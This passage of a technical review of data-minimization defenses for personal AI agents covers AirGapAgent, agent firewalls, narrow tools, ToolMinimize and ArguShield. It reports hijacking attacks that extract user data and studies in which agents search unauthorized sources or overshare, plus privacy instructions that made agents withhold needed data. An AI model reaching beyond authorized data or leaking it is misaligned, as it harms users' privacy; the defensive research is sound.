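Isolation can't correct the minimizer's mistakes. If the minimizer wrongly releases the user's age for a restaurant booking, a hijacking message may extract it from the conversational agent. On the full test, the minimizer withheld 90% of the inappropriate data on average, and the privacy score under attack was 93%, so the attacker got most of what the minimizer had wrongly released.

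Results vary widely between fields, which the averages don't show. The table gives results under attack for nine of the 26 fields. In the last column, the agent answered in its own words instead of choosing from a list.

| Field | Kept out by the minimizer | Privacy, multiple choice | Privacy, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly exercise hours | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| Age | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Name | 63% | 65% | 43% |
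| Gender | 73% | 73% | 39% |
| Email | 74% | 82% | 66% |
| Physical health | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| Pet ownership | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Medications | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Social security number | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The minimizer was most reliable with data that most people recognize as sensitive. It never released medications or social security numbers when it shouldn't have. It made more mistakes with everyday details such as name and age, perhaps because so many tasks need them. Leaking an age usually does less harm than leaking a diagnosis, but a company can use everyday details to match a customer to its other records.

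Withheld data can also leak through released data. The conversational agent can guess a name from an email address, and the name often suggests a gender. The minimizer evaluates each field separately, so it can't reliably detect this kind of leak. A search for the minimal subset could at least compare combinations of fields.

Guessing doesn't explain every low score for free answers. The pets field scored only 30%, even though the minimizer never wrongly released anything about pets and nothing else in a profile obviously reveals whether someone has a cat. Under the paper's formula, only a refusal earns privacy points when the agent answers freely. An agent that makes up a pet therefore loses points, although false answers are safe under the threat model. This probably accounts for part of the drop in overall privacy under attack, from 93.2% with multiple choice to 84.2% with free answers.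 Invented answers can still cause problems, such as a restaurant planning a guest's meal around a shellfish allergy she doesn't have.

### How the task and the directive affect the result

The minimizer needs a specific task to select data precisely. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a domain, such as health care, instead of the task, AirGapAgent's average privacy score fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack.

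| Task | Privacy with the task named | Privacy with only the domain named |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's appointment | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Booking a table | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Flu vaccination | 99.7% | 56.7% |
| Restaurant ideas | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Film ideas | 95.7% | 50.0% |

The loss depends on how much the tasks in a domain differ. "Health care" is specific enough for a doctor's appointment, where most health data is appropriate, but a pharmacist giving a flu vaccine needs much less. From "recommendations" alone, the minimizer can't determine whether the user wants a film or a restaurant. The loss was very small for booking a table, probably because scheduling of any kind mainly involves contact details.

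A user who tells her agent to "sort out Friday" has specified little more than a domain. The agent should find out what she wants before it runs the minimizer, for the same reason that data protection law requires a specific purpose. It also has to keep the recipient's words out of the task description $t$. If it copies text from the restaurant's website into $t$, the recipient can influence the minimizer.

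The directive also affects the results. The default told the agent to share what was necessary for the goal. A more permissive directive also allowed personal facts that might make the interaction more pleasant. It increased utility, but the agent disclosed more under attack than it did with the default. The attack itself made little difference here, since the recipient still couldn't influence the minimizer. A stricter directive reduced utility without an attack and did well under attack.

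These comparisons are weaker evidence of which directive is best, because the researchers scored every directive against the answer key for the default one. If a user wants her agent to be chatty and tell the restaurant that the dinner is for her birthday, the test would count mentioning the birthday as a leak, even though the agent did what she asked.

### How far to trust the labels

To score an agent, the researchers needed to know which of the 208 combinations of field and task were appropriate. Gemini Ultra produced the labels and the researchers checked them by hand, without involving users. The model's labels were very consistent, with only one changing over 25 repetitions, but they could still be wrong. For instance, Gemini Ultra labeled a candidate's vacation preferences as appropriate to share with a recruiter arranging an interview, on the grounds that employers need certainty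 when they schedule shifts.

The researchers also compared Gemini Ultra's labels with those of Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and Mistral Large. All four models agreed on 153 combinations, and one disagreed with the other three on 36. They split evenly on the remaining 19, which included whether a social worker needs a client's name before discussing depression. For a restaurant booking, all four allowed sharing the guest's name and allergies but not medications or mental health, and they split on favorite food. So the labels are probably right for the data that matters most in such a booking, unless the models make the same mistakes.

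The method favored Gemini Ultra because the minimizers were graded against that model's own labels, and the researchers used similar wording in the labelling and minimization prompts. Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that this helps to explain why AirGapAgent had its highest utility with Gemini Ultra. GPT-4 may have lost some points for reasonable disagreements with the labels. A privacy score of 97% means that the agent nearly always withheld what Gemini Ultra would have withheld, which may not match what a particular user would want.

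### The minimizer reads everything

AirGapAgent keeps the medication list from the restaurant and from the conversational agent, but the minimizer's second step receives the user's entire profile. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies this minimizer as a trusted local component, but the experiment used large models that run on company servers. A user who set up AirGapAgent that way would keep most of her data from the restaurant but still send all of it to the model provider.

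The GDPR also applies when the minimizer reads the profile, so the provider would have to justify giving it the whole profile for every booking. In data lifecycle terms, AirGapAgent limits acquisition by the conversational agent and disclosure to the recipient, but not acquisition by the system as a whole.

One option is to select data by field name alone. The minimizer's first step already does this, and an ordinary program could do the second, since copying allowed fields from a list doesn't require a language model. Then no model would read the withheld values, and instructions hidden in them couldn't affect the program.

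This method's weakness is that a field's name doesn't always show whether its contents are needed. The paper's sample profiles list allergies to penicillin, pollen and dust mites. All four models classed the "allergies" field as appropriate for booking a table, but a restaurant doesn't need to know about any of these. Selecting by name would share them just as it would share a peanut allergy. Telling them apart requires checking the field's value.

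Most personal data isn't stored in labeled fields, and the only label on the clinic's letter may be "Your recent visit". A model has to read letters and emails before it can turn them into a structured profile. Bagdasarian and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by giving every agent a ready-made profile. They also assume that the data store is trustworthy, which is harder to defend for a mailbox because anyone, including the restaurant, can add text to it by sending an email.

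#### Running the minimizer on the user's device

Another option is to let the minimizer read everything but run it on the user's phone or laptop. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks beyond what models memorize in training, cites Rescriber, a tool that uses smaller models on the device to remove personal information from messages before they are sent to a cloud service.

The model has to be small enough to run on a phone. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma completed 73% of tasks as a local agent, but its weights alone take up about 6 GB even when compressed, which is too much for many devices. Gemma was handling the whole task, however. Selecting data is a narrower job, so a smaller, specialized model may be enough.

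*Minim* provides the best evidence for this. A small trained model on the user's device scores each screen element from 0 to 10 for necessity and for sensitivity. The program then uses fixed thresholds to filter what a remote agent sees. It removes elements with a necessity score below 1, replaces the content of the remaining ones with a placeholder if their sensitivity score is 5 or more, and leaves the rest unchanged.

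In 662 test cases, Minim let through 10.1% of the sensitive, irrelevant content that the full screen would have exposed, weighted by sensitivity and length. It kept 99.3% of the buttons and input fields that the tasks needed. Seven open models with ordinary prompts leaked between 19.4% and 31.2%, and the largest leaked the most, so a developer doesn't necessarily need a big model. The comparison somewhat favors Minim because its training data used the same scoring scheme as the test.

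Minim also protects against a different party, a remote agent that does its job but collects whatever it sees. Its tests included no hostile websites and didn't measure how much the agent learned over many steps. A user who wants protection from both her provider and the restaurant would have to combine a local filter with an isolated conversation.

#### Writing the rules in advance

A developer could also replace the minimizer with a fixed table of the fields each task may use. Bagdasarian and colleagues reject this approach because nobody can list every task and field in advance, especially when the data includes emails and images. But they accept that rules may work for simpler cases.

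The AirGapAgent experiment was such a simple case. It had only 208 combinations, and a table copied from the labels would have scored perfectly. The results do show that a language model can fill in most of such a table from a short description of the task. A developer could therefore draft fixed lists for common tasks by running the first step without any user's data, have a person correct them, and keep the minimizer for tasks nobody foresaw. This would work for bookings and forms, where the same few tasks recur.

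### Longer conversations and newer models

Every test of AirGapAgent consisted of one question and one answer. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this the most difficult setting for an attacker, who gets only one attempt. Real bookings involve several messages, which give the restaurant more chances to extract the data in $U_{\min}$. The restaurant still can't get anything outside $U_{\min}$, except through inference or escalation.

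*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, by Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, comes closest to replicating AirGapAgent on a newer model. Eugene Bagdasarian, AirGapAgent's lead author, is a co-author, so the work isn't fully independent. The researchers adapted AirGapAgent to GPT-5 and tested it on travel planning with *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark in which a user's agent and an outside agent talk over many turns. They compared it with their own design, which uses two filters they call firewalls. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

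| Data the attacker wanted | Adapted AirGapAgent | Two firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the trip and useful for it | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Related to the trip but private | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Unrelated to the trip | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| All privacy attacks | 67.3% | 5.5% |

This very poor result may not apply to the original AirGapAgent, because the adaptation differs from it in important ways. The adaptation checked only whether each item was relevant to the task, then released or blocked the whole item. The task was also very broad, covering activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance. That resembles the tests in which naming only the domain made AirGapAgent perform much worse.

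The high rate for unrelated data also suggests that the selection failed more than the isolation did. If the filter had kept unrelated data out, the attacker could hardly have obtained it. Perhaps relevant items contained irrelevant details, as the clinic's letter does. The result is therefore good evidence that selecting whole items doesn't work on realistic data with a loosely defined task, but it is weak evidence about narrow tasks with clearly separated fields.

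*NeuroFilter* (2026) presents another defense for agents and compares it with the firewalls. It leaves out AirGapAgent and similar designs because they don't filter incoming messages, so it adds no newer results for minimizers.

### Firewalls between agents

Abdelnabi and colleagues keep AirGapAgent's main idea of hiding the recipient's messages from the component that selects the data. Their data abstraction firewall sits between the user's data store and the user's agent. Whenever the agent looks something up, the firewall receives the raw result and a set of rules, but not the agent's query or the conversation. It passes on only as much detail as the rules allow. For example, a home address becomes "the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult".

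A language model writes the rules for each domain in advance, using example conversations. It needs normal conversations to learn what a task requires, and attacks to learn what to withhold. The rules for travel planning, which came to 109 lines, allow dietary restrictions, allow a budget only as a range, and block passport details.

The language converter firewall handles messages from the outside agent to the user's agent. A language model translates each message into a fixed set of fields, such as price per night and room type. An ordinary program then checks every field, discards anything that doesn't fit, and replaces free text such as a hotel's name with a code like "hotel_3". A false story about an emergency doesn't fit any field, so it never reaches the user's agent.

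*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes three firewalls, for input, data and trajectory, but the current version of the paper has the two described here.

With GPT-5, the two firewalls reduced the success rate of privacy attacks in travel planning from 88.5% to 7.8%. The rate fell from 55.8% to 7.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 67.2% to 9.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates without firewalls show that newer models were still vulnerable in 2025. GPT-5 completed 95.6% of the required parts of the task with the firewalls, compared with 96.6% without them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 90.5% to 86.7%.

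Each firewall helped on its own. With GPT-5, the success rate was 29.3% with data abstraction alone and 20.7% with the language converter alone. A developer who uses only a minimizer may therefore miss much of the available protection, at least when the agent needs some private data for the task and a recipient can keep asking for more.

The direct comparison with AirGapAgent slightly favored the firewalls because it used the same two invented users whose conversations had supplied the rules. With GPT-5, the success rate was 6.4% for those two users and 9.1% for two others. This difference is far too small to explain the gap of more than 60 points.

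Most of the remaining leaks involved the right kind of information in too much detail. The agent might mention "rock climbing and scuba diving" to an insurer when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. Reducing detail can also make information too vague to use, as in the paper's example of telling a kitchen that someone "has a food allergy". A recipient can still identify someone by combining several vague facts, and the firewalls don't check for this. They also can't detect a false price or rating that is in the right format.

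Like AirGapAgent, the firewalls depend on a trustworthy data store. They work best when a program can list the fields that a conversation needs, as in travel or insurance. In open-ended work, such as helping someone write or solve problems, far more of the exchange would be free text, and Abdelnabi and colleagues don't know how much of this work the firewalls can handle.

### When withheld data stays within reach

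In the experiment, AirGapAgent's conversational agent had no tools, so it had no other way to get a field that the minimizer withheld. An agent that works in the user's browser may find the same data in an account where she is already logged in.

In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a summary with the data for a task, except for one field that the website required. The missing data was available in other sources that the user hadn't authorized for the task, such as her files or order history. The agents could leave the field blank or ask the user, but they often searched those sources instead. In doing so, they collected other sensitive data, which the website's help texts then encouraged them to enter in optional fields. This happened without hidden instructions on the websites, while the agents were still trying to complete the user's task.

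Across three agent systems and six models, the average rate of unauthorized disclosure was about 37%. The measure is strict because it counts every optional field as unauthorized, even ones that some users would happily fill in. But the disclosures also included data about other people, such as travel companions and family members. Disclosure fell by more than half when the summary contained everything the site required.

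Agents instructed to use only authorized sources still disclosed unauthorized data in 77% of the tasks they completed, and they completed only 30% of all tasks. For an agent with tools, the developer therefore has to enforce the minimizer's decisions on every source the agent can reach, and when a field is missing, the agent has to escalate instead of searching for it.

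## Limiting what an agent fetches and sends through its tools

Selecting the data in advance, as AirGapAgent does, works when the agent has nowhere else to get data. An agent with tools keeps collecting data after the task starts. To book Friday's table, it opens the user's calendar to check whether she is free. It needs only a yes or a no, but the calendar returns the whole day, including a four o'clock appointment with a psychiatrist. The restaurant's booking tool has a "notes" field, through which the agent could send any of these details to the restaurant.

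A developer can limit both what an agent fetches through its tools and what it sends. Limiting what it fetches keeps unneeded data out of the model's context, while limiting what it sends can only keep that data from the recipient, such as a restaurant.

### Several sources for the same fact

An agent can often get the same information from more than one source. For example, an agent booking a ride from the airport can find the arrival terminal by asking the user, checking a public flight-tracking page, or opening her travel account, which also contains her passport details.

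Biéchy and colleagues wrote 55 tasks of this kind, covering 11 types of personal information, and ran them with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The agent saw short descriptions of all three sources before it opened any, and the researchers tried every order of the descriptions. They counted a run as valid if the agent got an answer from at least one source and then completed the final step, such as booking the ride.

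The models opened the confidential source in 30% of valid runs on average, ranging from 10% for gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Gemma 4. The rate for gpt-oss-120b was low largely because it often asked the user instead, using no other source in 58% of its runs. When the user was unavailable, its rate rose to 42%, close to the average of 45%, and all five models were within seven points of each other. A developer who tests an agent only with a user available could therefore underestimate how often it opens confidential sources when the user is away. Describing the request as urgent did not change the average rate.

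The researchers also tried two kinds of guidance while the user was available. One was an instruction to protect her privacy and prefer the least intrusive source that was sufficient. The other was a label on each source, with "minimal" for asking the user, "low" for the public source and "extreme" for the confidential one.

| Guidance | Valid runs that opened the confidential source |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
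| Instruction only | 28.9% |
| Labels only | 22.7% |
| Instruction and labels | 14.9% |

The instruction alone reduced the rate by about 1 point and the labels alone reduced it by 7, but together they reduced it by 15. Perhaps the instruction steers the model away from intrusive sources and the labels let it identify them, though the experiment can't confirm this. Even with both, the agents opened the confidential source in about one in seven runs.

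Wrong labels can do harm. When Biéchy and colleagues swapped the labels for the user and the confidential source but kept the instruction, the average rate rose to 33.8%, worse than with no guidance. Most of the increase over the instruction alone came from gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron, while the false labels had no effect on Gemma. A company that supplies a tool has a reason to describe it as harmless, so someone else should write or check the label.

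The rates also varied widely by type of data. Nemotron opened the confidential source in 2% of runs about communications and 73% of runs about biometric or genetic data. Mistral's model did so in about half of its runs about health. Each type had only five tasks, so these figures are rough. All the models were small enough to run on a few chips, so the study doesn't show how the largest commercial models would behave.

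### One fact inside a whole record

An agent that chooses the right source can still collect too much by taking everything in it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 invented cases, such as reporting two laboratory values from a patient's record. For each case, the researchers listed in advance only the items the agent needed to complete the task correctly.

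They report two rates. The content exposure rate is the share of cases in which a tool result brought at least one listed item from outside that minimum into the agent's context. The probe leakage rate is the share of cases in which the agent disclosed a particular sensitive fact when the researchers asked about it after the agent had finished and they had disabled its tools. The table covers six of the ten agents. Its last column is the part of the probe leakage rate that comes from cases where the agent had also fetched surplus data.

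| Model | Tasks completed | Content exposure rate | Probe leakage rate | Leakage after surplus fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% | 33.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 46.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% | 40.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 45.6% |

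Claude Sonnet 4 fetched surplus personal data in just over half of cases. Agents that completed more tasks generally fetched more, but GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with less than half the exposure.

The probe leakage rate is harder to interpret. On average, 13% of cases had a disclosure even though the researchers had detected no surplus fetching. The model might have inferred the disclosed fact from data it legitimately had, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause in each case. The probe is also a stress test, since few users would ask an agent to repeat another person's secrets. The content exposure rate is a better measure of minimization, although it defines need strictly. Data that would have helped the agent confirm its answer counts as surplus, and one such item is enough for a case to count as exposure.

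An instruction helped more with content exposure than with the choice of sources. The researchers gave five of the agents a system prompt that listed protected categories, such as health and financial records. Content exposure fell by 3.7 to 12.7 percentage points, but more than half of the original exposure remained for every agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 48.2% to 36.5%.

Confidentiality warnings inside the records didn't reliably help. In 44 cases, the sensitive text included a notice such as "CONFIDENTIAL", and seven of the ten agents had more exposure, more leakage or both in these cases than in the rest. The cases also differed in other ways, so the notices may not have caused the difference. But a notice inside a record can't stop an agent from acquiring the sensitive text, because the agent reads the notice only after the record has entered its context.

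### Tools that return one field, or yes or no

A more reliable remedy is to change what the tool can return. The table shows how this would work for Friday's booking.

| What the agent needs to know | Broad tool | Narrow tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she is free at eight | Returns Friday's calendar | Returns "yes" or "no" for a stated time |
| Whether she is an adult | Returns her profile | Returns "yes" or "no" |
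| What the kitchen must avoid | Returns letters that mention "allergy" | Returns "peanuts" |

With the narrow tools, the model never receives the information about the psychiatrist and the antidepressants, so it can't reveal them to the restaurant, either by accident or when pressed. The Spanish regulator's example of asking an organizer about one guest, instead of downloading the guest list, follows the same principle. Zhang and colleagues recommend tools restricted to certain fields and limited views of a database, but they tested only the instruction. The case for narrow tools therefore rests on how the tools work, and these results don't measure how many tasks would fail because of them.

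The narrow tool has to replace the broad one. If a developer adds an allergy lookup but leaves the mailbox search in place, the agent can still choose the mailbox search. In the laboratory example from *PrivacyPeek*, a single tool accepted either the names of the two values or an asterisk, which requested the whole record. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the asterisk and also received the patient's national identity number and home address.

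Narrow tools also have weaknesses. An agent that asks "Is she free?" for every half hour of the week can reconstruct most of the calendar, so the tool should limit the number of questions. The agent also can't notice mistakes that only the withheld data would reveal. If a later letter from the clinic ruled out the peanut allergy, a stored field might still contain "peanuts", whereas an agent with both letters could see the contradiction. The user or a trusted program has to extract the field from the letters, and someone has to keep it up to date.

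Zhang and colleagues would have the person responsible for the workflow and a privacy reviewer or subject expert, rather than the agent, decide which fields a tool may return. A hospital can do this, but a personal assistant usually has no such reviewer, so the provider would have to choose the default fields and let the user change them. When a task needs a field that no tool returns, the agent should ask the user instead of opening the mailbox.

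### Why booking tools attract extra detail

A tool's schema, which lists each field, its type and whether it is required, shapes what an agent sends. A field for the number of guests accepts only a number, but a "notes" field accepts any information the model has.

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) reports that Shayesteh and Wilson examined 2,344 tool specifications from OpenAI's GPT ecosystem in 2026 and found at least one loosely constrained free-text field in 36.9% of them. These fields typically have names such as "query", "notes" and "context". An agent could put personal data in them, but the figure doesn't show how often this happens. Tools without such fields can also receive more data than they need. For example, a weather tool with a location field may get the street address of a clinic when it needs only the city.

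Agents that operate websites can disclose facts without typing them. In *SPILLAGE*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay. Each invented shopper's request mixed relevant and irrelevant facts. For example, a shopper who needs glucose test strips also mentions her divorce. The agent might reveal the divorce by typing "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" or by clicking on a product labeled "Divorce Party", and the shop can log either action.

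The researchers ran 180 tasks with two agent programs and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs in total. The table shows how many times agents using GPT-4o directly revealed an irrelevant fact.

| Website and agent program | In typed text | Through clicks and other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Browser-Use | 182 | 905 |
| Amazon, AutoGen | 4 | 223 |
| eBay, Browser-Use | 58 | 28 |
| eBay, AutoGen | 46 | 342 |

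Roh and colleagues conclude that actions reveal far more than text. This holds in three of these four combinations, but Browser-Use revealed more through text on eBay. The totals also count a fact again each time an action reveals it, and some of the facts, such as a preference for Bluetooth, were harmless. The study still matters to anyone who plans to check only what an agent types. On a restaurant site, an agent that knows about the antidepressants might click a filter for alcohol-free venues, and checking its typed text would not catch that.

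Warning the agent not to use irrelevant information may have made it overshare more. In a test by Roh and colleagues with 13 shoppers, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0% when the instructions included this warning. They suggest that the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant information, but 13 shoppers are too few to establish this. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started was more encouraging. With Browser-Use, task success rose in five of the six combinations of website and request style, by up to 17.9 points, and fell by 3.3 points in the other. These gains need an independent check because the agent itself reported whether it had succeeded.

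### ToolMinimize: rewriting the call

If the context already contains data the task doesn't need, a separate program can inspect each tool call before the agent sends it. Information-flow systems such as CaMeL and FIDES can block a call that breaks a policy, but this also stops the task. ToolMinimize, by Li and Xu, changes the contents of the call instead of blocking it.

Suppose a user asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and the agent puts the hospital's name and full address in the location field. ToolMinimize first classifies the contents. Its patterns and word lists recognize an address, a postcode and the name of a hospital that suggests a diagnosis. It then calculates a privacy cost for the call:

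$$PC = \sum_j S_j \cdot E \cdot N_j$$

Here $S_j$ is the sensitivity of item $j$, from 1 to 4. $E$ rises as the system's trust in the recipient falls, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data-processing contract. $N_j$ is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4, and the street address and postcode have 3 each. The weather service is an outside company and needs none of them, so $E$ and each $N_j$ are 1, and the formula gives $4 + 3 + 3 = 10$.

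The next step is to decide how to handle each field. A developer can annotate the schema with the minimum the tool needs, which in this case is a city. The program then applies one of the four operations described earlier, here generalization, and sends "New York, NY". The user still gets her forecast, and the tool receives no more detail about her location than it needs.

Without annotations, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and optional fields as unnecessary. If the restaurant's form for Friday's booking requires the user's title and has an optional field for dietary needs, these rules would keep the title and delete the peanut allergy. To prevent this, the developer would have to annotate the dietary field as necessary or tell the program that the user wants the restaurant to know about the allergy. The rules also give the company that writes the schema some control over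 what it receives. Li and Xu partly address this by flagging any schema that marks every field as necessary.

Even with annotations, free text can expose information the task doesn't need. If the schema marks "notes" as necessary, the basic version keeps everything in that field, including the mention of antidepressants. An optional extension uses GPT-4o to check whether the task needs each sensitive item, and removes the items it doesn't need. This takes about 800 milliseconds per call, compared with a median of under 2 milliseconds for the basic version, and gives another model access to the data.

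#### What the oversharing figures measure

Li and Xu give several figures for oversharing, which seem to conflict because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Calls it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 81–88% | Calls with at least one unnecessary sensitive item | 20 everyday tasks with three live models |
| 36–76% | The same | The same tasks, with an explicit privacy instruction |
| 99.7% | Calls with any sensitive data, necessary or not | Simulated calls from scenarios that contain personal data |

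Only the first two figures measure oversharing. The 99.7% would include even a minimal restaurant booking that contained only the user's surname, yet the paper's summary presents the figure of over 99% as evidence that oversharing is pervasive. The first two figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose requests that contained personal information. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old.

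#### How well the rewriting worked

On 307 calls from live models, ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. This reduction covers only the data the program detected. Its basic patterns found fewer than half of the direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and anything it missed went to the tool unchanged. Adding software that recognizes names raised the share found to 74%. The privacy cost is also better suited to comparing methods than to judging a single call, because it hardly correlated with three language models' ratings of how harmful each call was.

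Li and Xu report that 100% of the rewritten calls were valid, meaning that each call matched the schema and kept every field marked as necessary. A valid call may still not give the user what she wanted. When they ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed an address that the tool required, since a route planner can't direct someone to just "New York, NY".

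### ArguShield: keep, ask or hide

ArguShield also checks the call just before it leaves, but it doesn't rewrite values. It treats the agent's call as a draft and makes a separate decision about each value in it. For every value, it considers:

- the source, such as the user's request, her profile, an earlier tool result or the model's own inference
- the relevance to the task
- the recipient, and whether this tool may have the value for this purpose

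ArguShield then applies a fixed rule to these findings. It hides a value if the task doesn't support it, if the model inferred it without a reliable basis, or if it shouldn't go to this recipient. It keeps a value only if all three checks allow its release without asking the user. Otherwise it removes the value from the call and asks the user. It also logs the reason for each decision, so a developer can see why the agent sent a phone number, for example.

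Suppose the user wrote "Book a table for two on Friday at eight", and the agent drafted a call to the restaurant's booking tool. Fu and Fu's rules would probably lead to these decisions.

| Value in the draft | Source | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, eight o'clock, two people | Her request | Keep | She gave these details for this booking |
| Surname | Profile | Ask | The booking needs it, but she didn't say to share it |
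| Phone number | Profile | Ask | The restaurant may need to reach her |
| Peanut allergy | Clinic's letter | Ask | The kitchen needs it, but it comes from a medical record |
| Birthday | Profile | Hide | The booking doesn't need it |
| Antidepressants | Clinic's letter | Hide | The restaurant has no use for them |
| "Has been unwell lately" | Model's inference | Hide | Nothing reliable supports it |

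If she had mentioned the allergy in her request, ArguShield could keep it without asking. She didn't, so the booking produces three questions. The agent should put them on one screen, because people quickly stop reading prompts. A standing permission to give restaurants her surname would presumably remove one question.

ArguShield removes values that are waiting for the user's answer and can send the rest of the call. A booking without her surname fails, and she finds out, but one without her allergy may succeed and leave the kitchen unaware of it. A developer would therefore need an extra rule that holds back the whole booking until she answers the question about the allergy.

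ArguShield has two further gaps in this example. It makes one decision per value, so it can keep, ask about or hide a remark such as "peanut allergy, takes antidepressants", but it can't remove only part of it. It also looks for each value in the user's data to establish the source. The data contains her date of birth but not "over 18", so the program might treat the less revealing version as an unsupported inference and hide it. ToolMinimize's extension could remove the mention of antidepressants from the remark, so the two methods might work well together.

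#### Results and the simulated user

Fu and Fu tested four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Reviewers had labeled each value "keep," "ask" or "hide." The unauthorized release rate is the share of values labeled "ask" or "hide" that the system sent without asking. The table gives averages for the 60 standard tasks. The instruction's figures are also averaged across the four models.

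| Protection | Unauthorized release | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction only | 4% | 75% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 97% |

On the 60 high-risk tasks, which had stricter limits on recipients and purposes, ArguShield reduced unauthorized release from 76% to 6%. The paper's breakdown by domain gives slightly different starting figures, with 81% instead of 84% for standard tasks.

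With the instruction alone, agents released even less data than with ArguShield, but they completed over a fifth fewer tasks. DeepSeek's model completed only 55% of the standard tasks with the instruction, compared with 98% without it. Instructions barely changed which sources agents opened in *PrivacySkills*, but in this evaluation they made some agents withhold data that the task needed. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a privacy instruction without testing it on the specific model and tasks.

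A simulated user answered ArguShield's questions. The completion rate assumes that the user approves every value the task requires, but 93% of the tasks still succeeded when the simulated user refused everything. The assumption matters more for privacy, because the unauthorized release rate counts only what the system sends without asking. If a user approves a value that the reviewers wanted to hide, the disclosure doesn't count. People who approve prompts without reading them would therefore disclose more than the 9% rate reflects.

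Most of ArguShield's remaining errors were overly cautious, with 43% withholding too much and 39% asking an unnecessary question. The other 18% released too much. On standard tasks, the system wrongly sent 55% of low-consequence values, such as preferences, but only 2% of high-consequence ones, such as medical and financial data. Removing the check of the recipient increased unauthorized release more than removing either of the other two checks.

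Fu and Fu also tested the rules on tasks they hadn't designed from scratch. With tool schemas from 26 public servers, unauthorized release fell from 84% to 3% and every task still succeeded. On 123 web tasks from an existing benchmark, unauthorized release fell from 75% to 13%, and task success fell from 97% to 94%. For the web tasks, they had to add software that presented each of the agent's actions as a list of values. A developer would need similar software to detect a click that reveals personal information, and the program would still have to recognize what the click implies.

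### Choosing where to put the limit

For recurring tasks such as bookings, narrow tools are the best place to start, because the model can't leak data it never receives. Outgoing calls still need a check, since an agent that needs the user's surname for a restaurant booking could also send it to a weather service. Tasks that nobody foresaw may require broad tools, and the check on outgoing calls then has to prevent most of the leaks. None of these studies tested narrow tools and an outgoing check together, so it is unknown how much of the remaining leakage the combination would stop.

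| Control point | What the model sees | What the recipient sees | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset chosen in advance, as in AirGapAgent | The subset and anything its tools return | At most what the model sees | The minimizer, under the user's directive | The agent finds a withheld item through a tool |
| Instruction and labels on sources | Everything in the sources it opens | Whatever the model sends | The agent | The agent opens the confidential source anyway, or a label is wrong |
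| Narrow tools | One field, or yes or no | At most that answer | The developer, in advance | The field is out of date, or repeated questions reveal the whole record |
| Rewritten calls, as in ToolMinimize | Everything the agent fetched | A reduced version of the call | The schema's author and the program's rules | The program misses sensitive data or removes an address the task needs |
| Keep, ask or hide, as in ArguShield | Everything the agent fetched | Values the program keeps or the user approves | Fixed rules, then the user | The user approves without reading, or one remark mixes needed and surplus data |

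## Keeping data from one task out of the next

An agent can minimize data correctly in every task and still reveal too much over a year. It can remember the user's peanut allergy from a restaurant booking and mention it in a letter to her landlord. Its logs can accumulate the data selected for each booking until they hold much of the user data store. A company that receives a few harmless facts with each booking can combine them into a profile.

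### Three bookings and a diagnosis

Suppose a user is on kidney dialysis, a treatment in which a machine cleans the blood, usually several times a week. Her agent makes three bookings through the same travel company:

- a restaurant table, with a request for a low-salt meal
- a taxi to a medical building at 6:45 on Monday morning, returning at noon
- a hotel in Lisbon within walking distance of a particular hospital

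The agent sends only the data each booking needs, and each booking has an ordinary explanation. Many people avoid salt, the medical building also has a dentist, and the hospital may be close to tourist sights.

The company can estimate the chance of dialysis from all three. Let $O$ be the odds that a customer is on dialysis before she books anything. Let $L_i$ be how many times likelier booking $i$ is from someone on dialysis than from anyone else. If the bookings are otherwise unrelated, the odds after all three are

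$$O' = O \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3$$

The table uses illustrative values of $O = 1/1000$, $L_1 = 5$, $L_2 = 50$ and $L_3 = 40$.

| What the company sees | Probability of dialysis |
|---|---|
| No bookings | 0.1% |
| The meal only | 0.5% |
| The taxi only | 4.8% |
| The hotel only | 3.8% |
| All three | 91% |

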